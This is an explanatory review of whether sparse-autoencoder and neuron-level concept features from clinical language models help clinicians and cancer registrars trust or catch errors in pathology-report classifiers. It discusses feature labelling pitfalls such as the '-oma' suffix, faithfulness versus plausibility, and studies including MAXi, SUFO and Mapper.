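# Whether concept features from clinical language models help clinicians trust or check cancer-text classifiers

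## Cancer-text classifiers and the features inside them

A cancer-text classifier reads a clinical document, usually a pathology report, and assigns it a cancer category, such as the organ where a tumour began or its cell type. Cancer registries, the public bodies that count cancer cases, use these programs to reduce the time staff spend reading reports. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which give an answer without a reason. In 2023 researchers showed that they could split a language model's internal activity into thousands of parts and give many of them human-readable names. Some physicians now propose showing these names to clinicians to help them decide whether to trust a prediction. This would help only if the named parts are related to how the model reached its prediction, and if clinicians who see them catch more of its mistakes.

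### The task and the people who check it

Registries record a fixed set of facts about each tumour. *Learning from Lost Provenance* (2026) studies sorting by tumour group and lists the other facts: histology (the tumour's microscopic type), primary site (the organ where it began), laterality (left or right), behaviour (benign or malignant, for instance) and stage. The number of categories a classifier chooses from varies widely. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025), the classifier had to pick one of 69 primary sites for each report. The 128,649 reports came from New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah, and certified tumour registrars had labelled them by hand. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (Hands, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier at the Kentucky Cancer Registry that only separates reports the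 registry must record from reports it can ignore.

An invented report shows where the difficulty lies:

> Specimen: lung, right lower lobe, wedge resection. History: sigmoid colectomy for cancer, 2021. Microscopic: glands of adenocarcinoma with central necrosis; tumour cells positive for CK20 and CDX2, negative for TTF-1. Separate 4 mm nodule: granuloma. Diagnosis: metastatic adenocarcinoma, consistent with colonic origin.

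The correct primary site is the colon. Bowel tumours usually make the proteins CK20 and CDX2, whereas lung adenocarcinomas usually make TTF-1, and the conclusion is in the diagnosis line. But the specimen is lung tissue, and "lung" is the second word of the report. A classifier that relies on the specimen line will return "lung", and anyone who accepts that answer will wrongly add a lung cancer case to the statistics.

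The pathologist who signed the report has seen the slides and would spot a wrong label at once, but few pathologists routinely check registry codes. An oncologist may see the label later, when it determines which trial or guideline applies to the patient. Cancer registrars work only from documents, often fast. In Kentucky, a single registrar, called an Oncology Data Specialist, sorts each incoming report quickly and errs towards keeping it. To check how good those quick labels were, Hands and colleagues had two other specialists read 600 reports in full and a third settle the disagreements.

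The reports in Kentucky's training data average 434 words, or about two minutes of reading. An explanation saves a registrar time only if it can be read faster than the report itself.

### From text to internal activity

Many current classifiers are transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "adenocarcinoma" may become several. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises the lists layer by layer. Each layer contains an attention step, which adds information from other tokens to each token's list, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each list separately. After a few layers, the numbers for "adenocarcinoma" can also reflect other words in the text, such as "metastatic" and "colonic". The classifier converts the final numbers into one score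 per category and returns the highest-scoring category.

The list of numbers at one token and one layer is written *h*, and each entry of *h* is a neuron. Occasionally a neuron corresponds roughly to one concept, such as lung cancer or metastasis, but usually it responds to several unrelated things, and researchers then call it polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

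The leading explanation, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked out on very small networks, is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so features share neurons. Suppose one neuron stores *h* = *a* − *b*, where *a* is how strongly the text concerns lung cancer and *b* is how strongly it resembles an HTTP request. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so if *a* and *b* never occur together, ReLU(*h*) gives back *a* and ReLU(−*h*) gives back *b*. When a text does contain both, say *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the neuron holds 1, and the readout wrongly gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Such errors are rare if the two features are rare, and the network saves a neuron. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the most likely to share space. In a model of clinical text, these would include mentions of uncommon tumours.

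Superposition, as this sharing is called, is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a network with a separate, non-overlapping direction for every feature will still have polysemantic neurons if those directions do not line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues add a case in which training favours a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. In their example, a model has one on-off neuron and sees four equally likely kinds of text, each followed by its own next word. If the neuron switches on for one kind only, the model predicts that kind perfectly and guesses among three words otherwise, at an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it switches on for two kinds, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7.

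Whatever the cause, reading a classifier neuron by neuron is unpromising.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. It rewrites *h* as a longer list *f*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

h′ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖h − h′‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

Here W_e and W_d are tables of adjustable numbers, and b_e and b_d are adjustable offsets. Each entry of *f* is one feature, and the matching column of W_d is its direction, the pattern across neurons that the feature contributes to the reconstruction. The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction of *h*. The sum penalizes feature activity, which favors reconstructions with few active features, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Researchers usually fix the length of each column of W_d at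 one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking *f* and lengthening the columns to compensate. Bricken and colleagues also subtract b_d from *h* before encoding, which is equivalent to choosing a different b_e.

Training an autoencoder requires a large amount of recorded activity. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion recordings from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with 64 features for every entry of *h* on Pythia-70M, a small public language model. Their crowdworkers rated these features significantly more interpretable than neurons, which is the method's main attraction.

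The rebuilt h′ never exactly matches *h*, so a list of active features shown to a clinician leaves out part of *h*. In the autoencoders of Marks and colleagues, the missing part accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance. It may still matter, because a component with little variance can have a large effect on the output, as Shi and colleagues note.

The penalty can also keep a feature inactive on text that matches its name. Shi and colleagues describe the mechanism, which Chanin and colleagues derived earlier. In a hypothetical pathology example, an autoencoder has one feature for "carcinoma" and another for "small cell carcinoma". A report of small cell carcinoma should activate both, for a penalty of 2 if each has strength 1. But the autoencoder can add the carcinoma direction to the column for small cell carcinoma and leave the general feature off. The reconstruction stays the same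 and the penalty drops to 1 (or about 1.4 if the columns must have length one). In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for words beginning with S failed to activate on "short" in this way. A clinician who sees no "carcinoma" in the list of active features therefore cannot conclude that the model missed the carcinoma.

### How a feature gets its name

Training produces a set of numbered features, which another language model now usually names afterwards. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the typical routine, in which a language model is given a few texts from across the range of a feature's activity, writes a description of ten to twenty tokens, and then predicts from the description alone where the feature will be active in other texts.

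A feature's label depends a good deal on the texts used to write and test it. Many labels are based on the few texts that activate the feature most. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter protocol, which adds weaker examples to the strong ones and then tests the label on new texts, including some that activate a feature with a similar direction but not the feature itself. For a feature labelled "lung cancer", such a text might be a report about the colon. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model also writes new texts from the description, and the researchers check whether those texts activate the feature.

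*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) helps explain the caution. It examined the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT, a widely used language model. In Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect those about what songs mean, but in Wikipedia sentences it seemed to detect dated historical events, and in novels its top sentences showed people pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases. The researchers then repeated the exercise with random directions, which are mixtures of neurons with no expected meaning. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-sentence sets for neurons and 82 per cent of those for random directions, compared with 14 per cent for sentences drawn at random. The samples were small (25 neurons and 33 directions) and these were not SAE features. Still, finding a convincing theme in a feature's top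 ten texts is very little evidence that the feature is real. Automated scores do not fully solve this problem. Shi and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### A disease or a suffix

An entry on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, illustrates the problem. It describes feature 25396 of an autoencoder on layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a general language model not designed for pathology. The feature is one of 32,768 in the autoencoder and is active on 0.172 per cent of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini language model labelled it "terms related to tumor types, specifically focusing on 'oma' and its various forms".

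A feature that seems to represent tumours may instead respond to the letters "-oma". Features for word endings do exist. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the top two features active on the word "growing" in the small model of Bricken and colleagues capture the "-ing" form. The ending "-oma" is a poor guide to cancer. Affixes, an online dictionary of word parts, defines it as "a tumour or other abnormal growth" and includes the fibroma, which is benign. A granuloma is a knot of inflamed tissue, not a tumour.

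A few words would be enough to tell the possibilities apart:

| Word in the text | If the feature detects the suffix | If it detects tumours | If it detects cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| lymphoma | active | active | active |
| small cell lung cancer | silent | active | active |
| fibroma | active | active | silent |
| granuloma | active | silent | silent |
| pneumonia | silent | silent | silent |

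Words in the top row, such as "lymphoma" and "melanoma", are likely to be among a feature's strongest texts under all three readings, so someone writing a label from those texts cannot tell which reading is correct. In the invented report above, a suffix feature would be active on the harmless granuloma, so a screen that displayed it as "tumor types" would be misleading.

Neuronpedia also lists the tokens that a feature's direction would make more likely if it fed straight into the output. For feature 25396, these include "contents", "orderly" and "CONTRIBUTORS", and none are about tumours. The list doesn't support the medical reading, but it is weak evidence because later layers transform layer 2's output.

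Neuronpedia gives two machine-written names for a feature from another small model, GPT-2. GPT-4o-mini called it "references to lymphoma and related medical conditions", and the older GPT-3.5-turbo called it "mentions of the term 'oma'". The token it promotes most is "oma", followed by other word fragments such as "iba" and "pha". A clinician would think of a disease on reading the newer name but of spelling on reading the older one. Another Neuronpedia entry has one label about geographical proper nouns and another about "oma" as a sign of tumours. Both labels could describe a feature that detects the suffix, since Sonoma also ends in "oma", but nothing in the entry confirms this.

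Some cancer features are less doubtful. One that Neuronpedia lists as "Cancer and treatments" promotes "oncology", "tumor" and "cancer", which share no ending. Another Neuronpedia feature promotes "malignant", "carcinoma" and the Spanish "cáncer". The simplest thing these words have in common is their meaning, but a list of promoted tokens does not show which texts activate the feature.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives a rule for deciding whether a feature represents a concept. A judge looks at ten typical strong activations. The feature counts as a concept only if a meaning best explains at least six of them and no surface rule, such as an exact word or a fixed phrase, explains the set by itself. If eight of the ten texts contained a word ending in "-oma", the feature would fail, even if all ten were about tumours. Published labels have rarely passed a test of this sort, so *Beyond the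 Black Box* (2026) uses Neuronpedia's descriptions as a cross-check, not as ground truth.

### The case for showing features to clinicians

The fullest case for using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in medicine is *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Metzger, Patil et al., 2026), a viewpoint in JMIR AI by physicians and researchers at Mount Sinai and Brown. Metzger, Patil and colleagues note that clinicians have no established way to check how a language model reaches a decision, and argue that this hinders the trust needed for full adoption. They argue that SAEs can identify which learned concepts a model prioritises at a given layer. If a model recommended an unsafe drug, an analysis might show whether it had ignored an allergy in the prompt or had learned a false association in training.

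Their worked example is a patient with acute heart failure. The clinician would see features such as "interstitial edema", "cardiomegaly on chest x-ray" and "Xarelto" (an anticoagulant) beside the model's output. These raise suspicion, and the output becomes more meaningful if features for a raised NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, and a reduced ejection fraction are also active. The display could be a flowchart or a short text inside the electronic health record, and the stated aim is to "foster trust through deep clinician auditing".

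Metzger and colleagues call SAEs "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools", and say that features do not establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. They add that following features across layers should not be treated as a faithful reconstruction of the model's reasoning. They also note that one physician might name a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin" "myocardial infarction", while another might name it "unstable angina", and they recommend shared rubrics and records of disagreement.

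However, the viewpoint generated no data, and its heart failure example is hypothetical. Every feature in the example also corresponds to something a clinician could find in the chart. If "elevated NT-proBNP" is active because the chart contains a raised NT-proBNP, the display repeats the input, and the clinician still does not know whether the model used it. Busy staff may also find such a display hard to use. *Bridging trust and performance in intelligent systems*, a review of explanation methods, lists the difficulty of explaining them to clinicians as a drawback of SAEs and related techniques. The viewpoint concerns medical language models in general. Applied to cancer text, its claim would be that a registrar can better judge whether to accept the label "colon" when "metastasis" and "colonic origin" appear next to it.

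### Plausible, faithful, useful

That claim conflates three properties. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a person, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws roughly this distinction. Here, an explanation is useful if the expert who sees it makes better decisions.

A concept feature is a faithful explanation only if its name matches what it responds to and the feature contributes to the output. The "-oma" labels show how the first condition can fail. The second can fail even when the name is accurate, because a network may contain a feature without using it, as Shi and colleagues stress. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) makes the same point about probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a concept in a model's activity. A probe may pick up a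 mere correlation. To test whether a feature contributes to the output, researchers remove it (ablation) or turn it up or down (steering) and watch how the output changes. Alternatively, they can build a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then predicts the label from them.

The invented report shows that an explanation can have some of the three properties and lack others. Suppose the classifier wrongly returns "lung" and the screen shows a feature named "lung cancer". That looks plausible for a report on lung tissue, and a registrar in a hurry may accept it. Suppose instead that the screen shows "words after the heading Specimen", and that this artefact feature did drive the output. Few pathologists would regard that as a sensible reason for a diagnosis. The explanation is faithful, though, and it is useful because the bad reason shows the registrar what went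 wrong.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, because the explainer wants to persuade. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), however, found that plausibility and faithfulness rose together in explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. But GPT-4o judged the plausibility, and the paper urges caution because the sample was small. It would be rash to apply the finding to feature names.

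A clinician who trusts a classifier more will accept more of its labels, including wrong ones. Appropriate reliance means accepting the label when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In a made-up example, a classifier labels 90 of 100 reports correctly. Without feature names, a registrar accepts 80 of the correct labels and 6 of the 10 wrong ones. Whenever she rejects a label, she reads the full report and finds the right answer, so she ends with 6 errors. With feature names, she accepts 88 of the correct labels and 9 of the wrong ones. Because she accepts 97 labels instead of 86, she works faster, and she would very likely say in a survey that she trusts the classifier more, but she ends with 9 errors instead of 6. To detect this, a study has to know which labels were wrong and count separately how many of those the registrar accepted.

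## Features extracted from models that read cancer text

No published study seems to have tested this question directly, though there may be a very recent one. Such a study would identify neurons in a cancer-text classifier that respond to particular tumour types, name them, and record what registrars or pathologists do when they see the names. Research on sparse probing, which measures how well a handful of neurons can predict a label, has used a set of cancer documents. Researchers have also built a classifier with one unit per tumour class, studied how trained models arrange reports by label, and trained sparse autoencoders on hospital notes. None of this work appears to have measured whether the features help clinicians catch errors.

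### One unit per tumour class

The surest way to get a unit that represents lung cancer is to assign one before training. Martina, Ventura and Frasconi (2020) did this in *Classification of cancer pathology reports*, using 1,592,385 anonymised Italian records from the Tuscany cancer registry. Registry experts had coded the tumour in about 6 per cent of them, and cleaning left 85,170 labelled reports. Martina and colleagues dropped the rarest categories, leaving the models to choose among 61 primary sites or 134 cell types. They trained the models on the older reports and tested them on the newest fifth, which is more realistic than a random split because writing habits and terminology change.

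The study belongs to an earlier generation. Most of its models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, here in both directions. At each word position *t* the network produces a list of numbers, *u*. The standard model, called MAX, keeps the highest value that each entry of *u* reaches anywhere in the report, and a final layer turns these values into class scores. The interpretable version, MAXi, has no final layer. Its list has exactly one entry per class, and the score for class *j* is simply

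score_j = max over t of u_{j,t}

The lung unit has a value at every word, and its highest value is the report's lung score. If MAXi returns "lung", anyone can look up the position that produced the answer.

For MAXi itself, this explanation is faithful but limited. The value at one position also depends on the surrounding words, because the network carries information along the text. In the invented report from the previous section, the colon unit might peak at "origin" because the network has just processed "colonic". The peak shows where the network combined the evidence, which may not be at the word that supplied it.

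Martina and colleagues underlined words in three sample reports, using a different colour for each class. In a prostate report, the most strongly underlined words were the Italian for "prostatic" and "prostate", followed by PSA and the Gleason score, a grade of how aggressive a prostate tumour is. Another report described a polyp "20 cm from the anal orifice". The registry had coded it as rectum, and MAXi linked "anal orifice" to both rectum and anus. Martina and colleagues point out that the rectum is only about 12 cm long, which suggests the sample came from the colon and the registry's code was wrong. But a registrar would learn this from the number in the text, and MAXi seems to have matched the words without using the distance.

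The third report came from a patient with fluid around the lung and nodules in the abdominal wall. MAXi underlined the protein stain results, which Martina and colleagues find sensible because tumours that are positive for CK7 and negative for CK20 often come from the lung. Yet the same line gives a negative result for TTF-1, which counts against lung adenocarcinoma. MAXi also linked "pleural" to the ovary, which they explain by noting that ovarian cancer often spreads to the lining of the lung. A reader with enough medical knowledge can justify almost any underlined word this way. Martina and colleagues interpreted the underlined words themselves and report no trial with registrars or pathologists.

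The extra transparency reduced accuracy, especially for rare categories. F1 in the table is a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a model misses members of a class or assigns the class wrongly.

| | MAX | MAXi |
|---|---|---|
| Primary site correct | 90.3% | 88.0% |
| Cell type correct | 84.6% | 73.4% |
| F1, sites with under 100 test reports | 53.1 | 31.4 |
| F1, cell types with under 100 test reports | 53.8 | 25.1 |

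A registry might therefore prefer to run MAX and use MAXi only to explain its answers. To see how well this could work, Martina and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of reports on which the two models return the same class. It was 91.8 per cent for primary site and 78.3 per cent for cell type. MAXi would therefore explain a different site from the one MAX returned in about one report in twelve, and a different cell type in more than one in five.

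Fidelity in this sense compares only the models' answers, not the reasons for them. On the invented report, MAX might return "colon" because of the diagnosis line and MAXi because of the CK20 and CDX2 results, and the pair would still count as a perfect match. Much of the agreement also follows from the models' accuracy alone. MAX gets 9.7 per cent of sites wrong and MAXi 12.0 per cent, so they would agree on 78.3 per cent of reports even if they never erred on the same one. A support vector machine, a much simpler classifier that uses word counts, got 89.7 per cent of sites right, so it must agree with MAX on at least 80 per cent of reports, however differently it works.

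The overall figure also does not separate out MAX's errors, the cases that matter most to a registrar. The accuracies and the fidelity imply that MAXi repeated between 39 and 70 per cent of MAX's wrong sites. For the other errors, at least 30 per cent of the total, MAXi would underline words supporting a different site. A registrar might take the mismatch as a useful warning, but she would not learn why MAX went wrong.

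Martina and colleagues also trained a new network on only the few words that MAXi ranked highest in each report, and its accuracy was high. These words evidently contain enough information to identify the site, which is expected given that word counts do nearly as well as a neural network. But this doesn't show that MAX relied on them. MAXi had also, in effect, classified each report before ranking its words, so the selection itself could reveal MAXi's prediction.

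### Neurons named after training

The closest published match to a search for tumour-type neurons is a study of news text. In *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) trained a recurrent network to sort 127,600 news items into world, sports, business, and science or technology. The network was right 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then tried to name the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer.

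For each neuron, they collected the test items that activated it to at least 80 per cent of its maximum and those that activated it to 20 per cent or less. They took the characteristic words of the high group, dropped those that were also common in the low group, and matched the rest to nouns in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. This gave names such as "software, code, internet". GPT-4 then wrote 20 sentences containing each neuron's concept and 20 without it. A name passed if at least eight of ten concept sentences activated the neuron strongly. Of the 53 neurons with usable names, 31 passed on the first half of the sentences, and 25 of those passed again on the second half.

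This is a fairer test than looking at a neuron's top ten texts, because the sentences are new. But seven of the 25 neurons are named with the same three terms, "Iraq, Gaza Strip, Baghdad", in varying order. The layer sits just before the output, so its neurons largely correspond to the four classes. The same procedure on a cancer-text classifier would probably find several neurons called "lung", which would repeat the predicted label without explaining it.

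The contrast sentences would also have to be much harder. A sentence about football is an easy negative for a neuron about Iraq, but a neuron called "lung cancer" should be tested on reports like the invented one, where the tissue is lung and the tumour came from the colon. Das and colleagues conclude that concepts activate the neurons and that the neurons influence the output. Their experiment supports the first claim, but they didn't remove or alter any neurons to test the second. No clinicians took part.

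Features for specific tumours may well exist in larger models, but their names are as unsettled as those of the "-oma" features. Neuronpedia lists a feature in Gemma-2-27B, a general model from Google, that one naming model called "tumors and neoplasms" and another called names of specific brain and spinal tumours. A registrar could not tell the tumour site from the broader name. The narrower name would suggest the nervous system, although the feature's examples include melanoma, which usually starts in the skin.

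### Two directions and the reports that fall outside the clusters

In *Diagnosing Transformers*, Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023) studied the shape of a model's internal activity rather than named features within it, and a clinician read some of the reports this analysis picked out. The study used 2,907 reports on prostates removed at the University of California, San Francisco, between 2001 and 2018. The classifiers did not have to identify the organ, since every tumour was in the prostate. They extracted the primary and secondary Gleason grades, whether tumour reached the cut edge of the specimen, and whether it had invaded the seminal vesicles.

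Hsu and colleagues compared five transformers, each with about 110 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. BERT and TNLR were trained on general text. BioBERT and Clinical BioBERT started from BERT and were trained further on biomedical text, while PubMedBERT was trained only on biomedical abstracts. The set of analyses is called SUFO, after its four parts: supervised probing, unsupervised similarity, feature dynamics and outliers.

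To probe the models, Hsu and colleagues froze each one and trained only a final layer on its output. PubMedBERT scored an average F1 of 0.494 (on a scale from 0 to 1), BERT 0.493 and a network with random weights 0.421. With fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model to the task, all five models averaged above 0.91. Hsu and colleagues stress that PubMedBERT's features were the most informative before fine-tuning, but its lead over BERT is negligible. The gain from fine-tuning matters more for explanations, because most of what separates one Gleason grade from another in these classifiers arose at that stage, particularly in the middle and later layers. Names given to features in the original model might therefore no longer fit the fine-tuned one.

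After fine-tuning, PubMedBERT recognised 67 per cent of reports with the rarest primary grade, grade 5, against 100 per cent for Clinical BioBERT. Hsu and colleagues conclude that PubMedBERT overfits to rare classes, learning the training examples too closely and failing on new ones. But the test set contained only about ten grade 5 reports, since grade 5 made up 3 per cent of the data and the test set was 11 per cent of it. They tried to confirm the result on MedNLI, a public set of clinical sentence pairs, with similarly uneven classes. Both models recognised only 4 per cent of the rarest class there, and the gap in their performance came from the middle-sized class.

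The finding most relevant to concept features is what Hsu and colleagues call sparsification. The model's last layer represents each report as 768 numbers. After fine-tuning, the first two principal components, the directions along which reports differ most, accounted for an average of 95 per cent of the variation. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added these two components back to a version of the layer rebuilt without them.

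These two directions are the same for every report, whereas the active features of a sparse autoencoder change from text to text. A layer that only has to separate three grades can do so with two directions, because three clusters fit on a plane. Most reports did cluster by label. Showing a clinician where a report falls on this plane would therefore mostly tell her which grade the model was about to give.

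The plane is more informative about reports that fall outside the main clusters. Hsu and colleagues drew a rectangle around each main cluster of training reports and treated any report outside the rectangles as an outlier. They then asked a urology clinician whether each outlier would be difficult for a person to classify, and why. The table shows how many the clinician judged difficult.

| Why the report is difficult | BERT | TNLR | BioBERT | Clinical BioBERT | PubMedBERT |
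|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label in the data is wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two parts of the report disagree | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Several findings combine into one label | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The fact is missing or the text is cut off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| The label requires interpretation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

One difficult report listed scores for five tumour nodules, from which the pathologist had worked out a final score. Another gave only a combined Gleason score of 7, and the reader had to infer from other details that it meant 3 + 4. In both cases a registrar would want to see the full text. A warning that the report is unlike those the model routinely handles could prompt her to read it, much as a classifier's abstention does.

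How well this would work is unclear, because only one clinician took part, she judged no ordinary reports for comparison, and the counts leave out the outliers that posed no difficulty. Hsu and colleagues infer that Clinical BioBERT and PubMedBERT are better at detecting missing information, but they base this on three and five reports, against none or one for the other models. PubMedBERT had the largest number of difficult outliers but was poor at grade 5, so a longer list does not indicate better classification. All the outliers came from the training set, whose labels the models had already seen, which makes the method better suited to finding wrong labels in old data than to checking new reports. The clinician read the reports themselves, so the exercise did not test whether she would have understood or trusted the features.

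Kraišniković, Harb and colleagues (2025) study German-language reports in *Fine-tuning Language Model Embeddings to Reveal Domain Knowledge*. They combine a fine-tuned German BERT model with an analysis of its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model, and are interested in decision scores that people can interpret. As in the prostate study, an embedding represents a whole text by its position relative to other texts. A score derived from an embedding needs separate evidence that it tracks the medical property it is named after.

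### A map of a registry classifier

In *Topological Interpretability for Deep-Learning*, Spannaus, Hanson and colleagues (2023) investigated whether a registry classifier relies on medically relevant information or on extraneous patterns. They trained the classifier, a convolutional network that detects patterns in runs of three to five words, on 236,519 reports from the Louisiana Tumor Registry. It predicts five facts at once, including primary site (66 classes) and histology (176 classes).

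Spannaus and colleagues mapped the model's internal activity using a method called Mapper, which cuts the data into overlapping slices, groups similar reports within each slice and draws a dot for each group. It joins two dots if they share a report. They sliced the data by the true label, the model's average prediction and its average confidence in the true label, so each region of the map contained reports of one cancer that the model classified about equally well. For each cancer, they selected the dots where the model was right more than 97 per cent of the time and collected the words from the reports in those dots.

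They then ranked the words. The model represents each word as a point *x* in a space of 300 dimensions, and the rank depends on the average squared distance from *x* to its *K* nearest neighbours among the words in reports with the same label:

d²(x) = (1/K) Σ ‖x − X_i‖²

A low value means the word lies in a crowded part of the space. Spannaus and colleagues treat these words as the ones associated with the class.

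The resulting lists are odd. The 25 top words for breast cancer start with "absent", "htn", "individual", "obvious" and "marked", and those for prostate cancer with "cellular", "firm", "htn", "marked" and "examined". Neither list includes "breast" or "prostate", and the two share 11 of their 25 words. Spannaus and colleagues find medical meaning in "htn" (hypertension), because studies have linked high blood pressure to both cancers, and in "kb", which they read as part of the protein name NF-κB. They also discuss the staging abbreviations "pN" and "ptnm", but neither is on the printed lists. A word that ranks highly for both cancers can hardly help a classifier tell them apart, even if it is medically meaningful. "Laboratories" and "blanchard", both on the prostate list, look like part of a letterhead and a surname. If the classifier did use them, they would be artefact features that a registry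 would want to know about.

The formula may explain much of this. It measures how many near neighbours a word has, not whether the word changes a prediction. In a plot of the word space, "cellular", "hemorrhagic" and "hyperplastic" sit in clusters, while the words most specific to a site, such as "prostate" and "lung", stand alone. The formula will therefore tend to rank these isolated words near the bottom, even if the classifier depends on them.

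The choice of *K* also affects the explanations. Spannaus and colleagues repeated the analysis on public newsgroup messages. With *K* at about 300 neighbours, the top words for an atheism group were mostly the email addresses and names of frequent posters. At about 600, they were words such as "hatred", "victims" and "oppression". The second list is easier to read, but the first may be closer to what the classifier had learned, since a regular poster's address is a strong clue to the group. Adjusting *K* until the words make sense could therefore replace faithful explanations with ones that are only plausible. The method also ranked "hi" above "software" in a message asking for advice on graphics software.

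Spannaus and colleagues show that their explanations are stable. They measured how much an explanation changes relative to a change in the input and took the largest value over 500 pathology reports, so lower scores mean more stable explanations. Their method scored 0.0013, against 0.02 for SHAP and 0.570 for LIME, two common methods that alter the input and score each word by its effect on the output. Stability is desirable because nearly identical reports should not get contradictory explanations. But a method that returned the same list for every report would score zero. The measure also depends on the scale of the word scores, so dividing them all by ten would divide the result by ten. Spannaus and colleagues conclude that the classifier has learned rules with clinically relevant content, but they report no review of the words by a pathologist or registrar.

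### Sparse autoencoders and unstable staging

Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026), at Ohio State University, applied sparse autoencoders to language models that answer questions about cancer cases. Their preprint covers OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical version of Meta's Llama 3. These are general-purpose or medical chat models, but one of their tasks was cancer staging, which means categorizing how far a cancer has spread. Modi and colleagues altered physician-validated oncology cases in 355 systematic ways.

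Changing only the format of the prompt shifted the models' staging accuracy by more than 50 per cent. The models also gave definite stages for cases that lacked the information needed to determine one. A clinician who read a single confident answer would have no sign that the same facts, laid out differently, could have produced a different stage.

To examine the models' internal activity, Modi and colleagues trained autoencoders on a billion tokens from 50,000 notes in MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records from Boston. That is 20,000 tokens per note, far more than most notes contain, so the training presumably reused the same text several times. The findings concern MedGemma and OpenBioLLM. Outsiders can't train an autoencoder on GPT-5 because OpenAI doesn't release its internal activity.

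In MedGemma, the features with high activity mostly encoded which word was present, and those with low activity encoded its meaning in context. OpenBioLLM spread the information evenly. If the MedGemma result holds up, it counts against the proposal to show clinicians a model's most active features. For example, the invented lines "lymph nodes: positive for carcinoma" and "lymph nodes: negative for carcinoma" share almost every word but lead to different stages. A screen with the ten strongest features might show "lymph node" and "carcinoma" for both, and omit the weaker features that encode whether the nodes contained tumour.

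It is less clear what the features reveal about the unstable staging. Modi and colleagues suggest that, because of the difference in encoding, a retrieval method, which adds looked-up documents to a prompt, may help one model and harm another. They recommend that hospitals validate each type of model separately, since equal benchmark scores do not mean that two models work alike. The staging results alone would support that advice. To trace a changed stage to a feature, researchers would have to take one case in two formats that produced different stages, find the features that differed, and alter them to see whether the stage changed back. The physicians' validation of the cases would help by establishing the correct stage, but they did not validate the names or relevance of the features.

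## Features extracted from models that read other clinical notes

Much of the research on named features in clinical language models uses discharge notes, the summaries that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. Hospital coders already label these notes with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list of diagnoses, so researchers can check whether a feature is active on notes with a particular code. Registries hold similar labels for pathology reports, so the methods should transfer easily. The findings may transfer less well, because a discharge note usually covers several illnesses. The models that process these notes predict a set of codes, a broad type of illness or the patient's risk of death, whereas a registry needs to know which organ a tumour came from.

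### The meaning of "and"

Models that assign ICD codes often score every token for every code, and software can highlight the top-scoring tokens as an explanation. These highlights can look absurd. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) describe a model that highlighted "and" for a postoperative wound infection. They suspected that the highlight made sense because, through attention, the list of numbers at "and" may contain information about the wound infection even though the word itself does not. Similarly, "with" in the invented pathology report's phrase "consistent with colonic origin" could carry the evidence for a colon tumour.

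Wu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of a medical language model with 110 million parameters, using clinical notes from MIMIC-III, an older database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. They removed one feature at a time by subtracting its contribution from the numbers representing the token, and recorded the codes that lost the most probability as that feature's entry in a dictionary. When the model highlights the word "and", a user can look up the codes supported by the features active on that word.

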